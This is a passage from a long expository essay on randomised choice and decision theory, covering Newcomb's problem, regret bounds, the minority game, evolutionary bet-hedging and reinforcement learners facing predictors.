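Lu argues that the agent should refuse the coin even if Death has this power, and compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of shots. The kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar on the hand. In the first kick, the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements, so the kicker should use the gadget to prevent an accurate prediction. In the second, the goalkeeper makes his prediction when the kicker steps onto the pitch and then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the gadget would then only leave a scar, and that Ahmed's case resembles this second kick.

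A club that kept its best scorers would see no difference between the two cases. If the goalkeeper saves 99% of ordinary shots with his eyes closed, kickers without the gadget score 1% of the time and kickers with it score 50%. Lu accepts that CDT agents will do badly in Ahmed's problem, but attributes this to their situation. On this view, a rational agent does the best it can with the options it has.

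### Repeated play against an opponent that adapts

Death knows the agent's policy from the beginning, but many opponents have to learn it by watching the agent. Online learning theory, which studies how to make repeated decisions without assumptions about what comes next, gives exact results for this situation.

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of n rounds, and an opponent sets each option's payoff for that round, between 0 and 1. The agent's regret is the difference between its total payoff and the total it would have received by sticking with whichever option was better overall, with the payoffs unchanged.

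An opponent that knows an agent's deterministic rule and the history can work out the agent's next choice, set that option's payoff to 0 and set the other's to 1. The agent then earns nothing over n rounds. Exactly one option pays 1 in each round, so the two options' totals add up to n, and the better one has at least n/2. The agent's regret is therefore at least n/2, however sophisticated the rule is.

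James Hannan (1957), in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play*, showed that randomised rules can avoid this. His method adds random noise to each option's total past payoff and chooses the option with the larger result. The agent's average regret tends to zero even if the opponent knows the rule and all of the agent's past choices, as long as the opponent cannot foresee the next draw of noise.

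Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Gábor Lugosi present a rule with a short proof in their textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006). The agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to e^(ηG), where G is the option's total payoff so far and η is a small positive number. The option with the higher total is more likely to be chosen, but neither choice becomes certain.

The proof follows the sum of the two weights, W, which starts at 2. If a is the agent's expected payoff in a round, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding shows that W grows in that round by a factor of at most e^(ηa + η²/8). Let A be the agent's expected total after n rounds. Multiplying the factors gives

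W ≤ 2e^(ηA + η²n/8).

But W includes the weight of the better option. If B is that option's total, W is therefore at least e^(ηB). Taking logarithms and rearranging,

B − A ≤ (ln 2)/η + ηn/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln 2 / n), which gives

B − A ≤ √(n ln 2 / 2).

The expected regret is at most about 6 after 100 rounds and 59 after 10,000. This limit grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the limit on average regret per round falls from about 0.06 to 0.006.

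In matching pennies, this means the learning rule wins at least 4,941 of 10,000 rounds on average against any opponent that cannot foresee its draws. A fair coin wins 5,000 on average against such an opponent, whatever the opponent's habits. If the opponent favours one side enough that always choosing tails would win 60% of the time, the learning rule wins at least 5,941 rounds on average. Selection would therefore favour the learner over a coin-flipper against opponents with such a bias, but would slightly favour the coin-flipper against opponents good enough to hold the learner to its minimum.

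An agent can have low regret and still earn little. In repeated rounds of Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a constant two-boxer always finds the opaque box empty and earns $1,000 per round. Its regret is zero, because taking only the opaque box would have earned it nothing. A constant one-boxer earns $1,000,000 per round but has a regret of $1,000 per round, because it could have taken the small prize as well. The regret calculation holds the contents of the opaque box fixed, although a different policy would have changed them.

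### Evolved unpredictability and the minority game

Animals fleeing predators face a version of matching pennies. A pursuer that extrapolates its prey's path can intercept the prey, so the prey gains by turning unexpectedly. A regular zigzag works only until the pursuer learns the pattern. Biologists call this kind of adaptively unpredictable behaviour protean.

In *Protean Behavior in Dynamic Games* (1994), Geoffrey Miller and Dave Cliff argued that competition between pursuers and evaders should produce unpredictable behaviour, and proposed simulations in which the two evolve together. In results they published two years later, good pursuers and good evaders did evolve from poor beginnings, but each side was closely adapted to its opponents' current tactics. The simulations therefore support the idea of an arms race more directly than the idea that evaders end up moving at random, since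 a new fixed trick can also defeat a pursuer adapted to the old one.

In the minority game, a habit loses once too many players share it. The physicists Challet and Zhang introduced the game in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (1997). An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win a point. Players know only which side won in recent rounds. Each player has a few strategies, which are tables that give a choice for every possible recent history, and uses whichever would have won most often so far.

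Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated 101 such agents, each with two random strategies. They ran the game 32 times for each length of memory. When the agents remembered fewer than six rounds, none of them won significantly more than half the time. With the shortest memories, the group as a whole did much worse than 101 coin-flippers would have.

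The reason is that agents with short memories learn the same lesson from the same events. If side 1 wins after a particular sequence of results, every strategy that calls for side 1 after that sequence gains a point. About three quarters of the agents have at least one such strategy among their two, and they are likely to choose side 1 the next time the sequence occurs. They crowd onto side 1 and lose. The strategies that call for side 0 then gain a point, which levels the scores, and the cycle repeats.

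We can estimate how much this lowers the agents' win rate. In a group of 101 coin-flippers, the smaller side has 46.5 members on average, so each wins about 46% of the time. In a crowded round, only 25% of the agents win. If crowded rounds alternated with rounds in which the agents split as if by chance, the agents would win about 36% of the time. A single coin-flipper among them would win half of the crowded rounds and 46% of the others, or about 48% overall. If agents were copied in proportion to their payoffs, coin-flippers would at first increase by about a third per generation relative to the others. As coin-flippers became more common, the crowds would shrink, and so would the coin-flippers' advantage.

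Longer memories reverse the result. With a memory of six rounds, the agents that Savit and colleagues simulated did better as a group than coin-flippers, and some won more than half the time. With so many possible histories and strategies, the agents no longer all react in the same way. As memory grows further, the group's performance falls back towards that of coin-flippers. According to *How To Attain Maximum Profit In Minority Game?*, players beat random choice on average when 2^(m+1), where m is the memory length, is close to the number of players times the number of strategies each one has. For 101 players with two strategies each, that product is 202, which corresponds to a memory of between six and seven rounds.

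Challet and Zhang also added selection by periodically replacing the worst player with a clone of the best, sometimes giving the clone one new strategy. The two sides became more evenly matched over time, so more players won. When they left out the new strategies, the population filled with clones of one player, which chose the same side and wasted most of the available points. In another run, players started with a memory of two rounds, and clones could gain or lose a little memory at random. The average memory increased and then levelled off. *Evolution in Minority Games II. Games with Variable Strategy Spaces* reports that many of the game's general features remain when agents change their strategies under selection.

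These runs favoured players with longer memories, but none of the players could choose at random. Challet and Zhang excluded random play because generating random numbers would take more bits than their players had. A player that chose at random might have spread early, when memories were short, and reduced the advantage of a longer memory.

### The random entry in Axelrod's tournament

The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described a tournament in which a random program came last. He invited game theorists to submit programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, received 14 and added the random program, which cooperated or defected with equal probability. Each program played every other for 200 moves. The payoffs for each move were 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma example. The random program averaged 276 points per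 game. The winner, Tit for Tat, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's last move, averaged 504.

The random program was as unpredictable as the coin-flipper in matching pennies, but this did not protect it. In matching pennies, a rival has to know which side the agent will choose before it can exploit it. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the dominant option, so a rival can exploit the agent without predicting its move. In the repeated game, a program normally has a reason to cooperate, because defecting now may provoke the other program to defect later. The random program never reacted to anything, so its opponents could defect without provoking retaliation. Against it, a program that always cooperated would average 1.5 points per move, and one that always defected would average 3.

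Several of the submitted programs could take advantage of this. Some tested whether their opponent's moves looked random and, if so, defected from then on. Another estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection, and defected if there was no difference. Another defected for the rest of the game after its opponent defected once. Once an opponent defects permanently, the random program averages 0.5 points per move, or 100 over a whole game. Against Tit for Tat, which kept copying its moves, it averaged 2.25 points per move, or 450 over a whole game.

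The programs that earned the rewards of cooperation were ones their rivals could rely on. A reliable program still had to respond to its opponent's moves, because opponents can safely exploit one that always cooperates. It could also be partly unpredictable. Suppose a program copies its opponent's last move but forgives one defection in ten at random. An opponent that always cooperates with it still does better than one that always defects, earning 3 per move instead of about 1.4.

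## Random choice without a predictor: shared luck over many generations

Random choice can also spread when nobody is trying to predict the agent, if individuals who make the same choice share the same luck. Brennan and Lo (2011) give an example in *The Origin of Behavior*. Each year is wet with probability 0.6 and dry otherwise, and nobody can tell which in advance. Each individual lives for one year and performs one of two acts. Act A produces three offspring in a wet year and none in a dry one, and act B does the reverse. Offspring inherit their parent's policy.

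An individual that wants as many offspring as possible should choose A, because it can expect 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 offspring from A and only 1.2 from B. But if every member of a lineage reasons this way, the lineage dies out in the first dry year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Its expected size after ten years is still 357 times its original size, because it grows 59,049-fold if all ten years are wet.

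A large lineage whose members each toss a fair coin does much better. About half of them match the weather in any year, so the lineage grows by a factor of 1.5 whether the year is wet or dry. After ten years it is 58 times its original size. If the members instead choose A with probability 0.6, the lineage grows by a factor of 1.8 in wet years and 1.2 in dry ones. After six wet years and four dry ones, it is about 71 times its original size.

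### Geometric mean growth

Populations grow by multiplication, and variation in the factors lowers their product even when their ordinary average stays the same. Cooper (2013), in *How Portfolio Theory Parallels Evolutionary Biology and Predicts Design by Coin-flipping*, notes that ten 2s multiply to 1,024, whereas five 1s and five 3s, which also average 2, multiply to only 243. Long-run growth therefore depends on the geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would produce the same final size. For equal numbers of 1s and 3s, it is √3, or about 1.73.

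To find the best policy in the example, let w be the probability of a wet year and a the probability that an individual chooses A. A large lineage grows by a factor of 3a in a wet year and 3(1 − a) in a dry one. If W of the first T years are wet, the lineage has grown by a factor of

(3a)^W × (3(1 − a))^(T − W).

Over many years, the share of wet years approaches w, so the growth per year approaches the geometric mean

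G(a) = (3a)^w × (3(1 − a))^(1 − w).

The value of a that maximises G also maximises its logarithm,

ln G(a) = ln 3 + w ln a + (1 − w) ln(1 − a).

The slope of this curve is w/a − (1 − w)/(1 − a), which is zero when a = w. The slope falls as a rises, so the curve peaks there. The best policy is to choose A with probability 0.6, the probability of a wet year.

| Probability of A | Expected offspring | Growth in a wet year | Growth in a dry year | Long-run growth per year |
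|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.53 |
| 0.9 | 1.74 | 2.70 | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| 0.95 | 1.77 | 2.85 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 0 | 0 |

An individual that chooses A 95% of the time can expect more offspring than one that chooses A 60% of the time, but in the long run the first individual's lineage shrinks by about 12% a year.

In biology, bet-hedging means lowering the expected number of offspring in exchange for a higher geometric mean. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) shows this trade-off by approximating the logarithm of the geometric mean as the logarithm of the ordinary mean, minus the variance divided by twice the square of the mean. For the policy with a = 0.6, the approximation gives 1.533, and the exact value is 1.531.

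When the variation is large, a type with lower variance can do worse than another with the same mean, contrary to what the approximation suggests. Suppose one type leaves 3.03 offspring in 99% of years and none in the rest, while another leaves one or five with equal chance. Both average 3, and the first has a much lower variance, but it eventually dies out while the second grows by a factor of 2.24 per year. *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024) similarly finds that when the variation is skewed towards unusually good years, the type with the highest geometric mean may have a high variance.

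The effect of the geometric mean also takes time to appear. The lineage that always picks A has a 0.6 probability of being ahead of the others after one year, but only a 0.22 probability of still existing after three. Selection between the two randomising policies is much slower. If individuals with a = 0.6 start as 1% of a population of fair-coin-flippers, they typically need about 230 years to become half of it. A selection process that runs for only a year or two may therefore favour agents that a longer one would eliminate.

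### Adaptive coin-flipping

William Cooper and Robert Kaplan published the idea in 1982 as adaptive "coin-flipping". Cooper later explained it with rabbits that live where half of the winters are snowy. White rabbits triple in number in a snowy winter and stay at the same number in a snowless one, and dark rabbits do the reverse. Over ten winters, five of them snowy, an all-white or all-dark population grows 243-fold. A population that is half white and half dark at the start of every winter doubles each winter, so it grows 1,024-fold over the same period.

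A mixture of rabbits that breed true cannot keep this balance. After one snowy winter, white rabbits outnumber dark ones by three to one, and their young inherit the same colours. If half of the original rabbits were white, the population grows only 243-fold over the ten winters, as do the white and dark rabbits separately. An investor with money in two countries solves the same problem by moving money between them at the end of each year. Chance can restore the balance among the rabbits if their genes set only the probability of each colour, giving every newborn an even chance of being white whatever colour its parents were. Every winter then starts with a balanced population.

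The less successful colour can be worth keeping. If dark rabbits merely double in snowless winters, an all-white population still grows 243-fold over the ten winters and an all-dark one grows 32-fold, but one that is 75% white and 25% dark grows 298-fold. Kaplan and Cooper applied the same principle to amphibians, whose eggs and clutches vary greatly in size within a population, in *The Evolution of Developmental Plasticity in Reproductive Characteristics* (1984).

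A lineage can also get this balance without individual randomness. Suppose a company replaces its agents every year and numbers the new copies. If odd-numbered copies perform A and even-numbered copies perform B, the lineage grows exactly as fast as one of fair-coin-flippers, although no agent chooses at random. A parent that could prepare half of its offspring for wet weather and half for dry would do equally well. A mixture of fixed types can match coin-flippers for one generation, but after that something has to restore the proportions, because in the wet-and-dry-year example a single wet year leaves nobody who chooses B.

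The coin flips also have to be independent. If a company gives every copy of a program the same random seed, all the copies make the same choice. With a fair coin, the whole lineage then has a 50% chance of dying out each year, which is worse than the 40% chance for a lineage that always picks A.

### Brennan and Lo's model and probability matching

Brennan and Lo extend the example to any two acts and any numbers of offspring. Individuals reproduce asexually, live for one year and choose once between the two acts. They inherit their parent's exact probability of choosing each act, and everyone who performs the same act in the same year has the same number of offspring. Conditions in one year do not affect those in the next. The individuals do not need intelligence or even a nervous system.

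Let x_A and x_B be the numbers of offspring an individual leaves in a given year by choosing A or B. Brennan and Lo prove that a random policy is best when the average of x_A/x_B and the average of x_B/x_A are both greater than 1. If only the first is greater than 1, always choosing A is best, and if only the second is, always choosing B is best. The average of x_B/x_A matters because it is the number of offspring a rare B-chooser can expect for each one that its A-choosing neighbours have. If it is above 1, a population that always chooses A would gain by sometimes choosing B.

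The best policy matches the probabilities of the weather only for certain payoffs. If the wrong act leaves one offspring instead of none, the best policy chooses A with probability 0.7. If it leaves two, the best policy always chooses A, as the reasoner does. Random choice therefore has an advantage only when the wrong act leaves few enough offspring.

Where random choice wins, the fastest-growing policy takes over exponentially. Brennan and Lo suggest that this could explain probability matching, which researchers have seen in people and in animals from ants to primates. When people guess the tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, they tend to guess heads on about 60% of the tosses. They are then right about 52% of the time, but would be right 60% of the time if they always guessed heads.

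The model shows that selection can produce such a habit, but it fits the experiments only loosely. Its individuals choose once in their lives, whereas a person in an experiment guesses many times. If an individual made a hundred guesses and had offspring in proportion to the number it got right, most of the luck would average out within its lifetime. A lineage that always guessed heads would then grow faster than one that matched probabilities. Brennan and Lo also acknowledge that the model predicts nothing about choices too minor to affect reproduction, which probably include most laboratory guesses.

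### Independent luck and small lineages

The reasoner outgrows the coin-flipper if every individual has its own weather. In a large lineage that always picks A, about 60% of the members have wet weather each year, so the lineage reliably grows by a factor of 1.8 per generation. Relative to a lineage of fair-coin-flippers, it grows by a factor of 1.2 per generation, and so rises from 1% of the population to half in about 25 generations. Brennan and Lo calculate that the best policy under independent luck grows 17.6% faster per generation than the best policy under shared luck. After 50 generations, its population is about 3,325 times as large.

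Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, reports two approximate formulas by the biologist John Gillespie that show the same difference. In both, a type's fitness is its expected number of offspring minus a penalty for variance in that number. When luck is independent, the penalty is the variance divided by the population size, so it almost disappears in a large population. When luck is shared, the penalty is half the variance, however large the population is.

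Most real cases are between fully shared and fully separate luck. Copies of a trading program in one market share most of their luck, while copies that work for unrelated customers share much less. To handle a mixture, we average over the individuals' separate luck within each kind of year, then take the geometric mean across years. For example, suppose each individual's weather follows the general weather with probability s and is otherwise an independent draw with the same odds. Always choosing A is then best as long as s is below about 0.46. The best probability of choosing A is 0.92 when s is one half, and it falls to 0.6 when everyone shares the same weather.

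These formulas also require the lineage to be large enough for its members' random choices to average out. A single individual that chooses A with probability 0.6 has a 48% chance of leaving no offspring, compared with 40% for one that always chooses A. With ten members, the randomising lineage has only a 0.25% chance of dying out in its first year, because at least one member will nearly always match the weather. The lineage that always chooses A still has a 40% chance, however many members it has.

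### Offspring relative to the population

Cooper regards the rabbits that turn out to be the less successful colour as losers in a gamble that benefits the whole population, and calls this "coin-flipping altruism". Grafen (1999), in *Formal Darwinism, the individual-as-maximizing-agent analogy and bet-hedging*, replies that these rabbits make no sacrifice, because the right measure of success is an individual's number of offspring relative to how well everyone else does in the same year, not the absolute number. One offspring in a population of ten is 10% of the population, whereas a thousand in a population of a million are only 0.1% and will probably have fewer descendants in the distant future.

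In the wet-and-dry-year example, suppose everyone else chooses A with probability 0.6. The population then averages 1.8 offspring per head in a wet year and 1.2 in a dry one. The expected number of offspring relative to that average is

for A: 0.6 × 3/1.8 = 1,

for B: 0.4 × 3/1.2 = 1.

Offspring from B are worth more because they arrive when the population is small, and this exactly makes up for the rarity of dry years. If everyone else tosses a fair coin, the values are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B, so a mutant that chooses A more often would spread. In general, the values are w/a and (1 − w)/(1 − a), and their difference is the slope we set to zero to find the best policy. An individual that maximises its expected relative number of offspring therefore follows the rule that selection favours, and it does so by comparing ordinary expected values.

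Grafen bases this argument on a general result that John McNamara published in 1995. McNamara also showed that the same rule amounts to maximising the expected number of offspring under altered probabilities. Each kind of year gets less weight the better the population does in it. Here the weights are 0.6/1.8 for wet years and 0.4/1.2 for dry ones, which both equal 1/3, so an individual should act as if wet and dry years were equally likely.

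Okasha uses an example by the economist Arthur Robson to show that caring about absolute numbers of offspring can lead to a different choice than caring about relative numbers. Under the first option, everyone has nine offspring or everyone has one, with equal chance. Under the second, each individual has an independent, equal chance of 8.5 offspring or one. Someone who cares only about their own number of offspring should prefer the first, which offers nine rather than 8.5 at the same odds. But in the long run, a population grows by a factor of only 3 per generation under the first option, compared with 4.75 under the second. Individuals who cared about their number of offspring relative to others' would choose the second option, which selection favours. However, Okasha doubts that evolution could easily produce such individuals, since they would have to keep track of everyone else's offspring.

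This may be less of an obstacle for a company that selects programs, because it can count all of them. If it fills a fixed number of places in proportion to results, it already applies the relative measure, just as the replicator equation divides by the average payoff.

Grafen's reply answers the charge that individuals sacrifice themselves, but lineages with equal expected relative numbers can have different chances of survival. Suppose a few individuals that always choose A live in a population that chooses A with probability 0.6. Their expected share of the population next year equals their share this year, but their lineage dies out in the first dry year. The expected share doesn't show this because it averages rare large gains with likely extinction.

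### How far this resembles Newcomb's problem

In both situations, the best policy for a lineage includes acts that its members could improve on by their own standards. A one-boxer could always have taken another $1,000. An individual whose coin toss selects B could expect 0.6 more offspring by choosing A. A single departure from the policy barely affects a large lineage, but a lineage whose members always depart from it does badly.

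The cause is different, however, because an agent's policy cannot affect the chance of rain in the way that a policy adopted before the prediction affects the chance of a full box. Neither option is dominant, since A is better in a wet year and B in a dry one. CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend A to an agent that wants as many offspring of its own as possible, because neither its act nor its decision procedure is connected to the weather. To make such an agent randomise, we would have to change what it wants, whereas the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about agents that all want the same thing.

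Shared luck can still arise in Newcomb's problem and change which agents survive. Suppose that in each generation the predictor runs only one copy of each type, with fresh random numbers, and misreads the result 1% of the time. It then uses that one reading to decide whether to fill the opaque box for every copy of that type. One-boxers average $990,000, but in about one generation in a hundred they all find their boxes empty, earn nothing and leave no copies. Two-boxers survive because they always get at least the small prize, and the geometric mean of their earnings is about $1,070.

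Another type's members each independently take both boxes once in a thousand rounds. When their opaque boxes are empty, about one member in a thousand still collects $1,000 and can leave copies. The type's average payoff is about $989,000, slightly less than the one-boxers', but its geometric mean is about $859,000. If its population is large enough that some members always survive a generation of empty boxes, it outlasts both fixed types, even though f(q) is a straight line here and so no random policy has the highest average payoff. If the predictor examined every copy separately, its mistakes would average out within each generation, and the one-boxers would win.

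## What an agent learns from its own rewards when it is being predicted

Selection can also happen within a single agent that shifts towards whichever acts have earned it more. Whether such an agent learns to take one box or two depends largely on what the predictor tracks.

### One learner, two predictors

Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly against a predictor that ignores its past acts. The learner keeps its probability of one-boxing, q, constant for a long batch of rounds. It then compares its average reward from one-boxing with its average from two-boxing, and moves q slightly towards the act with the higher average. It never lets q reach 0 or 1, so it keeps trying both acts.

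Some predictors can predict the act itself, for example because they can usually reproduce the agent's random numbers. The average rewards are then the usual pM for taking one box and (1 − p)M + K for taking both. If p is above 0.5005, the learner raises q after every batch until it almost always takes one box.

Other predictors track only the policy. They know q but not how the draw will turn out, and they fill the box with probability f(q). Within a batch, both acts therefore find the box full equally often, and the averages are

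one box: f(q)M

both boxes: f(q)M + K.

Two-boxing earns K more than one-boxing at every value of q, so the same learner lowers q after every batch and eventually takes both boxes almost every time. The table shows how much this reduces its reward when f(q) = q.

| q | Average when it takes one box | Average when it takes both | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
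| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |

In each row, two-boxing earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, yet moving down a row costs the learner about $400,000 per round. The learner's records are accurate, but it compares only acts performed under the same policy. If it compared whole batches with different values of q, it would learn to one-box.

If a predictor foresees the draw with probability r and otherwise relies on q, one-boxing earns rM − K more on average than two-boxing. The learner therefore learns to one-box if the predictor foresees more than one draw in a thousand, which is the same threshold as under the cut-off at one half.

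With the usual prizes, the advantage of two-boxing is hard to detect. When q is 1/2 and the predictor tracks only the policy, the reward for either act typically differs from that act's average by about $500,000. The learner needs about two million rounds of each act before the $1,000 difference between the averages is twice its standard error. With prizes of 10 and 5, it needs only eight rounds of each.

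### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues prove general results about value-based learners, a common type of reinforcement learning agent, in environments where rewards can depend on the agent's policy. Such a learner keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of the reward it can expect from each act. When there is only one state, it updates the estimate after each reward by the rule

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × reward,

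where the learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest reward gets.

The learner also needs a rule for turning Q-values into choices. An ε-greedy learner performs the act with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε and otherwise tries one of the others. A softmax learner chooses each act with probability proportional to e^(Q/β), where β is called the temperature. At a high temperature the learner chooses almost evenly, and at a low one it nearly always performs the act with the highest Q-value. Unless they state otherwise, Bell and colleagues let ε or β shrink towards zero as the learner gains experience.

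Their central theorem concerns learners that eventually choose only acts with the highest Q-values, or very nearly the highest, and whose Q-values become accurate if their policy converges. If such a learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable one, meaning that every act it chooses is best given the policy itself. Otherwise, some other act would have a higher expected reward under that policy, the Q-values would come to reflect the difference, and the learner would move away from the policy.

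In Newcomb's problem with a policy-tracking predictor, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes every time. When f(q) = q, the best policy is to take one box every time, so a learner that meets the conditions can't converge to that policy.

A learner that stops exploring faces a weaker restriction. The acts it keeps performing must all earn the same reward, but an act it no longer tries may earn more. Such a learner can settle on one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing would earn K more.

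The loss from following Q-values can be severe. In an example from Bell and colleagues, an agent performs act 1 with probability q, and the expected rewards are

act 1: 1 − 100(q − 1/2)²

act 2: −100(q − 1/2)².

The best policy chooses act 1 with probability q = 0.505 and averages a reward of about 0.50 per round. But act 1 always gives a reward exactly 1 higher than act 2, so a learner that keeps exploring pushes q towards 1. At q = 1, it averages −24 per round.

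Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously, so that a tiny change in the policy makes only a tiny change in the odds. Without continuity, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death goes to whichever city the man is more likely to choose, and to Damascus if both are equally likely. Any policy that favours one city makes the other the better choice, and tossing a fair coin makes Aleppo better, so no policy is ratifiable. Bell and colleagues think continuity is realistic in many cases. For instance, a predictor that estimates an agent's probabilities by running it repeatedly will respond smoothly to small changes in them.

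### Learners that never settle

A learner may not reach a ratifiable policy even when one exists. In Death in Damascus, suppose survival is worth 10 and Death goes to each city with the same probability as the man does. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy. An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring can't converge to this policy, because it always strongly favours one city.

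A softmax learner can mix its choices more evenly. Bell and colleagues tested one on an asymmetric version in which the man gets 5 instead of 0 if he meets Death in Aleppo. Let a be the probability that he goes to Aleppo. The expected rewards are

Damascus: 10a

Aleppo: 5a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 5a.

They are equal when a = 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, averaging about 6.67 per round, compared with 5 for always going to Aleppo and 0 for always staying in Damascus.

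The temperature after n rounds was n^(−c), so a larger c meant faster cooling. For each value of c, Bell and colleagues ran the learner at least 20,000 times for 5,000 rounds. They counted a run as a success if Aleppo's Q-value ended at 5.5 or more, a threshold that separates learners that found the mixture from those stuck on Aleppo. The learner succeeded reliably when it cooled slowly enough. The graph of success rates had a kink at c = 0.5 every time they repeated the experiment. This may be because the error in an average of n rewards shrinks in proportion to n^(−0.5). If the temperature falls faster than that, small errors in the Q-values are enough to make the learner choose one city almost every time.

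Slowly lowering a softmax learner's temperature does not always make its policy converge. Bell and colleagues constructed a game with three acts, the Repellor Problem, whose only ratifiable policy is to choose all three equally often. Close to that policy, an act that becomes slightly more likely also becomes slightly more rewarding, so the learner chooses it still more often and drifts away from the policy. They prove that, with probability 1, the learner's policy never converges.

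Their other example is a form of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The opponent chooses each move with the same probability as the learner does. Bell and colleagues believe that neither softmax nor ε-greedy learners settle on a fixed policy in this game, though they have not proved it. In five runs, an ε-greedy learner kept changing which move it played most often, and each cycle took longer than the last.

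The learner does better here by failing to settle. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, which averages −3 per round because wins and losses are equally common. A player that always plays rock draws every round and averages 0, but this policy is not ratifiable because paper would win. The ε-greedy learner in the experiment explored in 1% of rounds. Whichever move it favours at the time, its opponent favours too, so most rounds are draws and it averages about −0.09.

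### Doing what has worked in the past

In reinforcement learning, the principle that an agent should repeat whatever has brought high rewards goes back to a psychological theory called the law of effect. Oesterheld (2018) argues in *Doing what has worked well in the past* that an agent that follows this law in a series of Newcomb-like problems will act as EDT recommends. The agent looks only at which rewards followed which choices in earlier problems with a similar structure. Its experience can therefore favour one decision theory over another, even though nobody can test what a two-boxer would have received by taking one box in the same round.

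Oesterheld calls the result trivial to prove. The average reward that has followed a choice is an estimate of the expected payoff given that choice, which is what EDT maximises. The estimate is good only if the agent has tried each option often enough and the past problems were like the present one.

This is consistent with the learner that comes to two-box when the predictor tracks its policy, because that learner also acts as EDT recommends to an agent that knows its own q. Once the agent knows q, its act gives no further evidence about the box, so its expected payoff is K higher if it two-boxes. Bell and colleagues attribute the difference from Oesterheld's result to what the learner assigns values to. Their learners select policies but assign values to acts. In Oesterheld's set-up, as in Albert and Heiner's, the learner assigns values directly to the policies or other options it chooses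 between, and comes to choose the one with the highest expected payoff in EDT's sense. If the options are "always take one box" and "always take both", it comes to one-box.

A learner can also mix up these two kinds of comparison. Suppose the prizes are 10 and 5, f(q) = q, and an ε-greedy learner averages all its past rewards for each act, with ε fixed at 1%. While it favours one-boxing, q is 0.99. One-boxing then averages 9.9, and two-boxing, which the learner occasionally tries, averages 14.9. Two-boxing soon has the higher average, so the learner switches. This lowers q to 0.01, so the opaque box is nearly always empty and two-boxing now averages only 5.1. After a few rounds, the overall average for two-boxing falls below 9.9 and the learner switches back.

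This cycle repeats, and the record for two-boxing stays around 9.9, which requires roughly one reward of about 5 for every reward of about 15. The learner therefore takes both boxes in only about 2% of rounds and earns about 9.9 per round. The careful learner that compares acts within each batch ends up with about 5.

The mistake increases the learner's reward because the learner credits one-boxing with rewards it received mostly while its policy was to one-box, and credits two-boxing with rewards it received mostly while its policy was to two-box. This benefit depends on the learner's initial policy, however. A learner that begins by favouring two-boxing will probably record average rewards near 0 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, and never switch.

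This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, because the learner's policy never converges. Even if ε shrinks to zero, the learner can keep switching back and forth as long as it explores infinitely often. Bell and colleagues have a separate theorem about how often such learners perform each act in the long run. Under it, an act can fall out of use even though it looks better each time the learner tries it, provided that it would earn less as a policy than the usual act does. Two-boxing meets this condition, since it earns 5 as a policy and one-boxing earns 10.

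### Deliberation that leads EDT to two-boxing

An agent can also revise its choice by thinking, before it receives any reward. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey used this to argue that a sufficiently reflective agent that follows EDT will take both boxes. If the predictor foresees the choice from the agent's beliefs and desires, an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already has all the evidence its choice could provide about what is in the box. Philosophers call this the "metatickle" defence of EDT because the beliefs and desires act like a tickle that reveals the box's contents.

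Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, tested the idea with a model of gradual deliberation. The agent becomes more confident that it will perform whichever act currently has the higher expected payoff in EDT's sense. Let g be the agent's probability that the box is full given one-boxing, minus its probability that the box is full given two-boxing. One-boxing is better by

gM − K,

so the agent leans towards one-boxing while g is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that g shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. An agent that leans towards one-boxing therefore becomes more confident until g is exactly 0.001. At that point the acts look equally good and deliberation stops, with the agent nearly but not quite certain that it will take one box.

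In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) keeps Skyrms's rule for how confidence changes but drops the link between g and certainty. He assumes instead that the two conditional probabilities move towards each other throughout deliberation and stay equal once they meet. The agent keeps learning about its own inclinations even when both acts look equally good. Under these assumptions, deliberation ends with the agent certain that it will take both boxes, as CDT recommends.

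For example, suppose the agent starts with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so g is 0.8, and each step of reflection halves g. For nine steps, the agent grows more confident that it will one-box. At the tenth, g falls below 0.001 and the agent starts to shift toward two-boxing. An agent that had to act after five steps would probably take one box.

According to Huttegger, g may remain above 0.001 if the agent believes that the predictor knows something about how the agent decides that the agent can't discover by reflection. The agent may then take one box. Huttegger describes such an agent as not acting with "integrity", because something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice. He considers this position uncomfortable but not irrational.

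A random seed that the predictor has copied could be such a hidden influence on a program. If the program chooses at random and can't inspect the seed, it can't get the predictor's information by reflection. A predictor that has access only to the program's policy has no such advantage over a program that has access to its own policy. So the condition Huttegger's result depends on is close to the distinction between predictors that track acts and those that track policies.

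### Hypotheses that promise rewards

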